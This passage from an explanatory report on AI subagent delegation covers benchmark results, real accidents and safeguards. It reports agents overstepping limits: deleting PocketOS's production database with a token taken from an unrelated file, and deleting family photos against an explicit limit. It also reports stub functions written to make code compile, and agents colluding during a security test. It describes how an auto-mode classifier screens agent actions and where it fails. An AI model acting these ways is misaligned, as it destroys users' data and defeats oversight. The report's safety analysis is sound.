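| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 13.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 6.3% |

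The overall index looks worse than it is. It is calculated as

index = match with the ideal plan × average benefit over a single agent

where a benefit of 50% means that the two did equally well on success, number of steps and cost. A model that followed every plan perfectly and broke even with a single agent would therefore score 50%, not 100%. GLM-5.3's 24.6% comes from a match of 51.1% and an average benefit of 48.0%.

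Even near-perfect delegation was expensive for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When Ding and colleagues put the ideal plans into its prompt, it solved about as many of the tasks it delegated as a single agent did. On those it solved, it took about 13% fewer steps, but its benefit score for cost implies that it spent about 3.2 times as much. Kimi K3 was the only model that improved on success, steps and cost together, and it delegated on only about a third of the tasks.

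In 305 of the 625 cases in which a model did better with subagents available, it never used one, so some of the apparent benefit did not come from delegation. Ding and colleagues suggest that the delegation instructions sometimes led the model to a better solution on its own. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain many of these cases, since the model also used no subagents in 254 of the 703 cases in which it did worse. When a task went from success to failure, the most common cause, found in over half the cases, was a failure in a subagent's work that carried through to the final result.

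GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents on 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need them. Ding and colleagues ran every model in a modified version of Kimi Code, which may have put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, but it used subagents just as readily in Codex. When Lyu and colleagues told it to delegate "when useful" there, it started subagents in every run, typically 7 to 10. If such a model misreads a vague request, the mistake will usually reach several agents, even when one could have done the whole job.

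## What do real accidents show about vague instructions and blast radius?

Benchmarks mostly count failed tests, but in real accidents people have lost production databases and years of family photos, sometimes within seconds. Each of the best-documented cases involves a single agent, and in several the user's instruction was quite clear.

### PocketOS: a fix nobody requested

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, deleted the company's production database and its backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing.

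The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed an access token for this and took one from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

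TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives a different version, in which PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. The two versions may describe the same facts, since the task was in staging but the token gave access to production. Crane was there, so his account is the better source on the task, but he also blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers. He doesn't quote the request he gave the agent.

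By Crane's account, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was out of scope however the instructions were worded. The instructions may still have had a gap, because one standing rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive Git commands without an explicit request but doesn't mention databases or hosting services. But the agent applied that rule to the deletion when Crane questioned it afterwards, so broader wording might not have changed anything.

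The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked, and Crane treats this answer as a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked why it broke the rules will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. A log of tool calls could show that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not that it was guessing. A news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, advises similar caution and adds that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

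Concurrency played no part, though several subagents meeting the same mismatch would have had more chances to choose this fix.

### DataTalks.Club: a clear request and a swapped file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches people to work with data. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the infrastructure behind its course platform, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a *state file* listing what it manages.

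1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.
2. He stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates.
3. While the agent was deleting them, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
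4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
5. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the network, the servers, a database holding two and a half years of coursework, and the database's automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found one snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

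Fortune (2026) traces the root cause to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion depended on the fourth step. Before that step, the laptop's state file presumably listed only the new resources, so the same command would have done roughly what Grigorev wanted.

Grigorev told the agent explicitly what to delete. He may have been less clear about the purpose of the old folder, since he meant it for comparison and doesn't say whether he told the agent not to install it. Even with only one agent, there was some concurrency, because he and the agent were both changing the set-up. He missed the swap, so when he let the command run, his idea of what it would delete was outdated, much like a stale read.

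The blast radius came from Grigorev's earlier decision to put his new website into the same Terraform set-up as the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for the accident and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

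### Clear instructions that didn't help

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make a series of repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly.

The eleventh required a fresh test copy, so the agent set out to delete the old one. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote its own deletion script and designed it not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Junctions work differently, and the script followed them.

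The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old test copy and 48,218 were live. It also wiped the stored objects and history in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

The developer had stated the constraint, and the agent seems to have tried to respect it but got a technical detail wrong, so vague instructions don't explain this accident. Asking first probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent would naturally have asked whether to delete the old test copy, and the developer would have said yes. Concurrency doesn't explain the accident either, since Centrum.cz describes the repairs as happening one after another.

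The script ran too fast for anyone to step in. In the earlier example of a misread deletion job, each agent deleted six files a minute. This script deleted about 540 a second, over 5,000 times as fast, so one agent with a script can easily do more damage than ten agents deleting files one at a time.

Company blogs describe several similar cases. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, cites a bug report in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to delete that folder, its command targeted the user's entire home directory, because `~` is the command-line symbol for it. Prisma, which makes database tools, cites a case in which a request to change one field in a database's structure ended with 87 production tables deleted. A settings file pointed to the production database, and nothing in the tool checked for this.

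In these cases, and in the DataTalks.Club deletion, the agent's command affected something other than its apparent target. UnderSpecBench found that agents often chose the wrong target when the request was vague about it. These accidents show that an agent can also hit the wrong target after a precise request, if a folder, file or setting refers to something unexpected. A longer brief would help only if its author already knew what the folder, file or setting referred to.

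Docker's blog also describes a case that fits neither pattern well, in which an agent broke an explicit limit. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

Most of these deletions happened during clean-up or repairs, partly because agents have more reason to delete things then. In PocketOS's case, the clean-up was also a side step that the user hadn't mentioned. Instructions usually describe the main job in far more detail than the side steps an agent might take.

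### Did the word "workflow" start a swarm of subagents?

A widely repeated story about Claude Code seems to combine two separate problems from the same week. In the story, typing the word "workflow" anywhere in a prompt could start too many subagents.

Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows on 28 May 2026 and told users to put the word "workflow" in a prompt to start one, according to Agentpedia. But the trigger also responded to prompts that merely mentioned a workflow. The newsletter *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) reported that the next day Anthropic added a way to switch the trigger off. According to a later issue, it often misfired when people were writing documentation or reviewing code. On 2 June, Anthropic changed the trigger to "ultracode", as its release notes confirm.

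This is a small case of ambiguity causing a fan-out. The user mentioned a word in passing, and the harness treated it as an instruction to plan work for many agents. The known harm was wasted tokens and interrupted sessions. Anthropic states in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* that Claude Code asks for confirmation the first time a workflow triggers, so an attentive user could have stopped at least the first misfire.

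The other problem came from a fault in Claude Code, not from wording. The fault made some sessions start too many parallel subagents, which used up customers' allowances faster than expected. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. PC Watch's *Anthropic、バグ修正に伴いClaude Pro/Maxの利用上限をリセット* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic traced the fault to the handling of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The model was issuing more parallel tool calls than intended, which Anthropic said was unrelated to dynamic workflows. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Pro and Max customers, but didn't say how many subagents the affected sessions had started.

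The only mention of a link between the two on Backlist, a site that collects online comments, is a developer's question about whether the keyword had been the issue. Some outlets also said that subagents multiplying in an endless loop caused a large outage on 2 June. The *Claude Code Daily Briefing* noted that The Register had confirmed the outage but not that cause.

Later changes have made accidental workflows less likely. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the keyword works only in a prompt that a person types, so it has no effect in a scheduled task or a relayed comment on someone's code. Claude Code also warns when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't pause the run.

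### Agents that destroyed each other's work

Accounts of several agents damaging each other's work are easier to find on developers' blogs and support forums than in the news, probably because the losses are usually small. One is a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. Three others come from developers who ran several agents on one project: kody-w's *Fleet Interference* (2026), 孫昊's *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, and Koehler's *Give Every AI Agent Its Own Git Worktree*.

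| Account | Access | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor forum | Parallel subagents edited one folder | They overwrote each other, and the recovery discarded unsaved changes with Git | Earlier work and project rules that nobody had committed |
| kody-w | A group of agents updated files that the developer's scripts also used | The developer's Git command mixed his changes with theirs and corrupted six files | A list of 136 simulated agents |
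| 孫昊 | Two sessions pushed to the same branch | The second replaced the first one's commits | Four files and 30 minutes of work, later recovered |
| Koehler | Five sessions worked in parallel | Their Git operations collided three times | About an hour of the developer's time |

The Cursor report is the closest to the problem of concurrent subagents, because one agent had started the others. That agent was splitting up a large piece of code, and several subagents with write permission worked in the same folder. The attempted recovery did more harm than the collision between their edits, because resetting a Git folder discards every uncommitted change in it, including work unrelated to the conflict. The agent then began to rewrite the missing work without first asking the user to save a checkpoint.

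The report doesn't include the briefs, so it isn't clear whether the orchestrator had assigned each subagent its own files. If it hadn't, this accident involved both a missing instruction and concurrent writes. In the other three cases, the developers had started separate sessions, and the instructions mattered less than the shared set-up.

Coven's *Many Familiars, One Cauldron* describes two weeks with up to nine sessions in a single Git folder and explains why collisions are likely in that setup. The folder has one set of working files and one staging area for the next commit, and ordinary Git commands work as if only one person were using them. An agent can therefore follow clear instructions and still commit another agent's half-finished changes.

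An agent can also conflict with a person's editor. Monperrus describes a fault in which the editor's autosave writes an empty file just before an agent creates the same file. The agent finds that the file exists and skips the rest of its work, so the content is lost without any error.

None of these accounts involves a duplicated outside action, like the 2,000 emails in the earlier example. Such accidents may be rare, or companies may prefer not to publicise them.

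Agents can also join in behaviour that nobody asked for. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents communicated during a security evaluation when they were supposed to be isolated, and that many of them joined a break-in at another company.

The multi-agent accidents in the table lost people hours of work at most, as far as the accounts show, while single agents deleted whole production systems. This fits the earlier point that permissions and the chance of recovery can matter more than the number of agents. However, this compares a few blog posts with a few news stories, and the two groups were published for different reasons.

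### How far accident reports can be trusted

News coverage favours large, sudden losses with a good quote. The developer who lost 48,218 files received a message that addressed them by name and began by asking them to stop and read, and TechRadar put the agent's admission in its headline. Vague instructions may far more often lead an agent to waste a morning on the wrong interpretation of a brief, but that rarely makes the news.

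Many articles can also rely on one account. Coverage of PocketOS mostly relies on Crane's post, which he wrote before the company recovered its data. The developer's Reddit post about the 48,218 files has since disappeared, so readers now depend on what journalists copied from it. Docker and Prisma describe accidents while promoting products that they say protect against them.

Reports of accidents with several agents are even less detailed. To explain such an accident properly, someone has to put all the agents' logs in order and work out what each agent had read at the time. Most developers have little reason to do this once they have recovered their files.

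The largest gap is that nobody has published a count of how often people use these agents, or how often they give them vague instructions. Without it, accidents can't show whether vagueness raises the risk. If v is the share of accidents that followed vague requests, and q is the share of all requests that are vague, then

risk after a vague request ÷ risk after a clear one = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

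Accident reports alone can't show whether vague requests are riskier than clear ones, because that also depends on how common vague requests are. If half of all accidents followed vague requests, for example, a vague request would be three times as risky as a clear one if a quarter of all requests were vague, but only a third as risky if three quarters were.

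## Which safeguards keep a misreading or a bad result from spreading?

No single safeguard would have prevented all the accidents that users have reported. A clearer brief couldn't have saved the 48,218 stock-options files, because the developer had already told the agent to leave the originals alone. A narrower access token would have protected PocketOS's database, but it wouldn't stop a subagent from researching the wrong year. A system therefore needs several safeguards in sequence, starting with a clear brief, then limits on what a subagent can do, then checks on its results, and finally a means of recovery if all of these fail.

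### What goes into a brief?

Anthropic's list for its Research system (objective, output format, tools and sources, boundaries) covers most of what a subagent needs. UT Austin's slides on orchestration add a stopping rule. In their example, a subagent investigating why a published schedule is out of date must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds the evidence that would show the work is done.

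Suppose the manager of a subscription service writes: "Sign-ups fell last month. Find out why and sort it out." If the orchestrator copies this into three briefs, each subagent has to decide what counts as a sign-up and whether "sort it out" allows changes to the website. All three might analyse the same figures, and one might edit the sign-up page.

A better set of briefs starts with the same three lines. A sign-up is a new account with a confirmed email address. The period is 1 to 30 November, compared with October. Nobody changes anything. Each subagent then gets its own part:

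| | Figures | Releases | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find which days, countries and devices account for the fall | List changes to the sign-up pages that could have caused it | Find out what trouble customers had signing up |
| Sources and tools | Accounts database, read-only | Code history and release notes, read-only | Support inbox, read-only |
| Boundaries | Don't look for causes | Don't analyse the figures | Don't reply to anyone |
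| Output | Daily sign-ups by country and device | Date, page and change for each release | Date, problem and number of customers |
| Success test | Daily figures add up to the monthly totals | The list accounts for every release | The counts add up to the number of messages |
| Stop and report | After 20 queries, or if two tables disagree | After 15 minutes, or if dates are missing | After 500 messages, or if the inbox doesn't go back to October |

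These briefs don't overlap, because each subagent has its own source. All three outputs include dates, so the orchestrator can compare when things happened. If the fall began on 12 November among phone users, and a new phone page went live that day, the page is a likely cause. The orchestrator would then propose a fix to the manager instead of making the change itself.

As the last row shows, a subagent that can't question the user can return early and describe the problem instead of guessing. The orchestrator can then ask the user.

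The shared opening lines are the riskiest part. If the manager meant paying customers, all three subagents will study the wrong thing and their results will still fit together, so the orchestrator should confirm that definition before starting the subagents. Good briefs also can't repair a bad division of the work. For example, if the company had halved its advertising, none of these subagents would discover it.

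How the orchestrator divides the work also affects how much each brief has to explain. Anthropic's guide for companies advises dividing work by the knowledge each part needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code was written that way. Research on Asian and European markets can go to separate agents. Garg (2026) reached a similar view in *The Orchestrator's Tax* after a Claude Code session in which two of four subagents each had to learn the same part of a program before they could start.

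The Specification Gap experiment supports detailed briefs, though even with the fullest brief, a pair of agents did much worse than a single agent. The experiment varied the overall level of detail rather than testing these six parts separately, so the list is based on engineering experience. The main drawbacks of including all six are slightly higher token use and a slightly later start.

### What a structured form can check

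Most briefs are free text, so an orchestrator can leave something out without any software noticing. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, make the orchestrator fill in a form with four fields each time it delegates:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including the criteria for success. C is the background the subagent needs, T is the list of tools it may use, and M is the model that will run it. The orchestrator can only delegate with this form or finish. The software starts a subagent with the chosen model, shows it only I and C, and lets it use only the tools in T. The subagent typically returns a summary, any files or references, and any error messages. Explicit error messages would help in Claude Code's sample workflow, where failed agents disappear from the list of results.

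Ruan and colleagues tested the context field on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. They report 86% correct answers when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited the orchestrator's whole context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. But the paper's results for the three difficulty levels imply 84%, 84% and 92%, a difference of only four questions. It's plausible that subagents miss earlier findings when the context is too short to include them or so long that they're hard to spot, but this is weak evidence.

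Models also seem able to learn to delegate well. A system with a small orchestrator (8 billion parameters) and Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent answered 57.0% of GAIA questions correctly. Training the orchestrator on examples from a stronger model raised this to 68.5%. The trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Structured delegation catches omissions better than misreadings. Software can reject a form with an empty field or a forbidden tool, but the instruction and the background are still free text. If the instruction mentions "the old report", the subagent may open the wrong file even though the form is complete. AOrchestra also cost $0.79 per GAIA question with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with $0.07 for a simple single agent using the same model. It answered 80% correctly and the single agent 49%, but this comparison doesn't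 separate the effect of the form from the effect of repeated attempts.

### Limits on effort and spending

Effort rules, such as those in Anthropic's Research system, are the mildest limit on how many subagents an orchestrator starts. In his standing instructions, Garg tells the orchestrator to prefer two to four subagents at a time and to consider merging tasks before it starts five or more. Both sets of rules come from engineering experience, and Garg warns that his numbers fit his own work with Claude Sonnet 5. A rule in a prompt also fails if the orchestrator doesn't follow it or treats every question as complex.

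A hard cap limits how much work a mistake can trigger. AOrchestra allows the orchestrator 10 attempts and each subagent 50 steps, so one question can never take more than 500 subagent steps. A spending cap should cover all the agents together. Suppose each agent may spend $2 and start five others, up to three layers of subagents. The orchestrator and its 155 subagents could spend $312 without any of them exceeding its own limit, whereas a shared $20 cap would stop them all once their combined spending reached that amount.

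A cap can also cut off good work, as the time limit did in the seqtk run. An orchestrator can reserve part of its budget for the join, but only if it can track how much is left. Martin reports that in the Fermat run with 1,000 agents, the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time. Caps also do little against a fast mistake, such as the script's deletion of the stock-options files.

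### Why inherited permissions enlarge the blast radius

Soldani distinguishes instructions, which are only advisory, from controls that software enforces, such as permission rules and *sandboxes* (environments that restrict which files and networks a program can reach). Writing "don't edit the code" in a brief makes an edit less likely, but removing the agent's editing tools makes it much harder.

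Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent is for read-only searching, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Subagents that users define can have much wider access, because a subagent inherits every tool if its definition doesn't list any, according to dak-dev, an individual developer's guide.

A subagent with only the permissions its task needs can do less damage when it makes a mistake. Suppose an orchestrator that can read logs, edit code and release new versions of a program starts ten subagents to read the logs. If they inherit all its permissions, all ten can release a version, though none needs to. They also know less than the orchestrator, which may have seen the user's request to release nothing before Friday. If each subagent has an independent 1% chance of making a needless release, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, compared with zero if they have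 no permission to release anything.

Credentials and folder access can also be restricted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork keeps the user's passwords out of the agent's working environment. Each session gets a token with limited rights, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. Cowork can also mount folders as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-delete setting would have saved the family photos in the Cowork accident, but it would also have kept the agent from removing the temporary files.

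Permission limits don't stop harmful actions inside the permitted area, and small software errors can defeat them. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow links before checking a path, because a link inside a permitted folder may lead outside it. The junctions in the stock-options accident were links of this kind.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain, since new tools often need new rules, but they can reduce interruptions. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. That figure comes from one company's product and measures convenience, not accidents. The case for narrow permissions rests mainly on the strong argument that an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

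### Do approval steps catch dangerous actions?

Asking a person to approve irreversible steps is a limited safeguard, because people often miss the dangerous ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when that prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others.

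Ten subagents that each ask for five approvals would produce 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a real database. Even so, the fall within a session suggests that people should reserve approvals for the few steps that can't be undone.

Asking users to approve a plan is probably more useful than asking them to approve each step. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. An orchestrator could likewise show the user its briefs before it starts the subagents.

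Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model (the classifier) checks risky actions before they run. In the experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something harmful. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only local branches.

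In tests on real use, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) without mentioning overwriting the branch's history. A vague request can mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

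The classifier that monitors a subagent receives the orchestrator's brief in place of the user's message, so everything in the brief looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the brief before the subagent starts and can refuse it. After the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions but can only attach a warning to the results. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks.

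Auto mode also lets agents edit files in the project folder without this check, because people can review those edits through version control. So the check wouldn't stop two subagents from overwriting each other's code. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

### When does a reviewer share the worker's misreading?

A *verification gate* is a check that a result must pass before other agents or outside systems can use it. Even a gate that misses some errors can greatly reduce the risk of failure, as in the earlier example of a ten-part program.

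Automated tests are usually the most dependable safeguard, but they cover only what their author thought of. Tests that a worker writes for its own work are weaker, because a worker that has misread its instructions will probably write tests that fit the misreading.

A separate reviewing subagent can look for problems that no test covers. Anthropic's guide for companies reports that this works well in many fields, because a reviewer needs only the result and the criteria, not the history of the work. The reviewer's main weakness is that it may approve a result after running one or two tests that pass, so the guide recommends telling it to run the full test suite and try inputs that should fail. In the guide's sample program, failed work goes back to the coding agent, and the program stops with an error after three failed attempts. This advice comes from experience, without published error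 rates.

A reviewer can repeat the worker's misreading in several ways:

- Both may have the same faulty brief. In the earlier example of the customer records, a reviewer with the orchestrator's brief would confirm that the files were gone, while a reviewer with the user's request could notice that they should have been archived.
- The reviewer may inherit the conversation it is supposed to check. Soldani warns that this can happen when a user creates a reviewing subagent casually.
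- The reviewer may be a copy of the worker's model and share its blind spots.

Comparing several subagents' results catches only misreadings that they don't share, and it means paying for the same job more than once.

The orchestrator also has to notice when a subagent never returns a result. It can keep a list of each part of the task, the subagent assigned to it and its status, and reassign a part if the first subagent fails. Without such a list, the orchestrator can mistake a crashed search for one that found nothing.

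### The Bun port: a test suite as the standard

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so it could test both versions.

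Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two reviewers checked it, and another agent fixed the faults they found. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning. In one case, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

A trial on three files couldn't reveal every problem that would appear at scale. About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with each other by using Git commands that set aside, restored or discarded changes across the whole folder. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid these commands, then divided 64 agents among four separate working copies.

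A vague instruction caused the next setback. Sumner wanted to "get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a unit of Rust code). When functions had errors, Claude replaced them with stubs, which compile but don't do the work, and it wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He had to add this rule, which suggests that the reviewers hadn't been catching the problem reliably.

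Compiling was a poor test of success because a stub can compile. The test suite was much harder to pass, since a stub fails any test that needs the function to work. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the new version later passed on all six platforms. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at roughly $165,000. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and few users noticed the change.

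This is good evidence that the whole process can work, but it comes from an Anthropic employee's account of a single project. Sumner didn't repeat the port without reviewers, so nobody can tell how many problems the reviewers caught that the tests would have missed.

Some of the tests used up network connections, wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Sumner writes that containing them required stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

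### The Fermat proofs: a proof checker as the standard

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem faced a stricter standard, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the intended one, so the agents could have given a valid proof of the wrong theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

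Lean has a stub-like placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof contains no "sorry" placeholders.

However, a strict checker doesn't keep agents organised. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the group that developed it, describes a single tree of statements linked by their proofs. Agents could look up which statements were ready to prove, and separate files let many of them work without editing the same one.

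The November run with 1,000 agents did not use Prove2Me. Martin describes several layers of protection: no agent had internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. A grader also checked each proof submitted to the shared version. This team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and produced a proof a seventh as long, but it had a newer model and could start from some of the earlier results.

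This run, described in the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), also shows how a lead agent can reassign stalled work. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved 3 of the 60 statements, and helpers had judged 47 too hard for the time available. The lead agent postponed those 47 and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the postponed statements. Near the end, about 750 helpers worked on the hardest one and split it into 2,418 subtasks. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it below 1%.

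Few requests come with a standard as good as either of these. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software is unusual because programs can check its outputs and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. In the sign-up example, a program can check that the daily figures add up to the monthly total, but it can't check that the orchestrator has correctly explained the fall.

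### Checkpoints, logs and stopping everyone

A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can resume. Anthropic's Research system saves regular checkpoints because restarting a long job after an error is expensive and frustrating for users. This works well for a crash, but if ten subagents started from a bad brief, resuming them from their latest checkpoints can preserve the misreading. The orchestrator needs a checkpoint from before it launched the subagents, so it can write new briefs.

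Checkpoints also don't reverse outside actions such as sending emails. Their effects have to be offset by further actions, where that is possible. Recovery can add to the damage, as the Git reset did in the Cursor forum report. Claude Code's auto mode now shows the classifier the state of the project before a command like that runs, so the classifier can account for uncommitted work.

Logs make it possible to find out what went wrong. Soldani explains that Claude Code can export a record of events, each with an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction. With subagents, the log also has to connect each tool call to its brief, and each brief to the user's request. The investigator can then tell whether the user, the orchestrator or the subagent introduced the mistake. Anthropic found that detailed records like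 these helped it diagnose complaints that its research agents had missed obvious information. Logs don't prevent damage unless someone is watching them, and they can contain private data.

Once someone finds a shared mistake, all the subagents should stop together. In the earlier example, ten subagents were each deleting six files a minute. If the user stops them one at a time, taking 20 seconds for each, the subagents delete another 110 files. A single command that stops all ten after 20 seconds limits the loss to 20 files.

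A group stop also has to prevent the orchestrator from starting replacements, cancel waiting tool calls, and end running scripts. Revoking a shared token can help stop actions on outside services. Auto mode has a related limit for a single session. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, it hands control back to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. The case for a group stop rests mostly on reasoning about timing, with some support from the late alert in the Airlock experiment.

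### Can more safeguards make the orchestrator worse?

Garg argues that extra delegation rules take up the orchestrator's context in every session and draw its attention away from the task. In his session with four subagents, the orchestrator suggested checking on their progress. Two checks each copied a subagent's full record, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context, where it stayed. The orchestrator rated this as worse than the duplicated work, but Garg had no measurements to confirm that.

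He later discovered that subagents didn't automatically receive the specialised instructions active in the main session. He first considered an approval step before every fan-out, but expected to soon be approving requests without reading them, much as Anthropic's testers did. Instead, he added the missing fact to the standing instructions and told the orchestrator to name the relevant instructions for each subagent. He required approval only for large batches and when it was unclear who owned a file.

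This is one developer's experience with one model, so it doesn't show how many rules are too many. The objection also applies mainly to rules in the prompt. A spending cap or a read-only credential works outside the orchestrator's context, so developers can enforce limits that way and keep the prompt for facts the orchestrator needs.

Using one agent makes most of these safeguards unnecessary, because there are no briefs to write or results to merge. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with one agent unless there is evidence that several would help. A single agent can still misread the user or delete the wrong database, so it needs narrow permissions and a way to recover. A middle option is to let one agent make all the changes and use read-only subagents for searching.

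Whether to use one agent or several often depends on how much there is to read. If the subscription service received 40 support messages in November, one agent could read them all, check the figures and look through the releases. If it received 40,000, separate subagents would make more sense.
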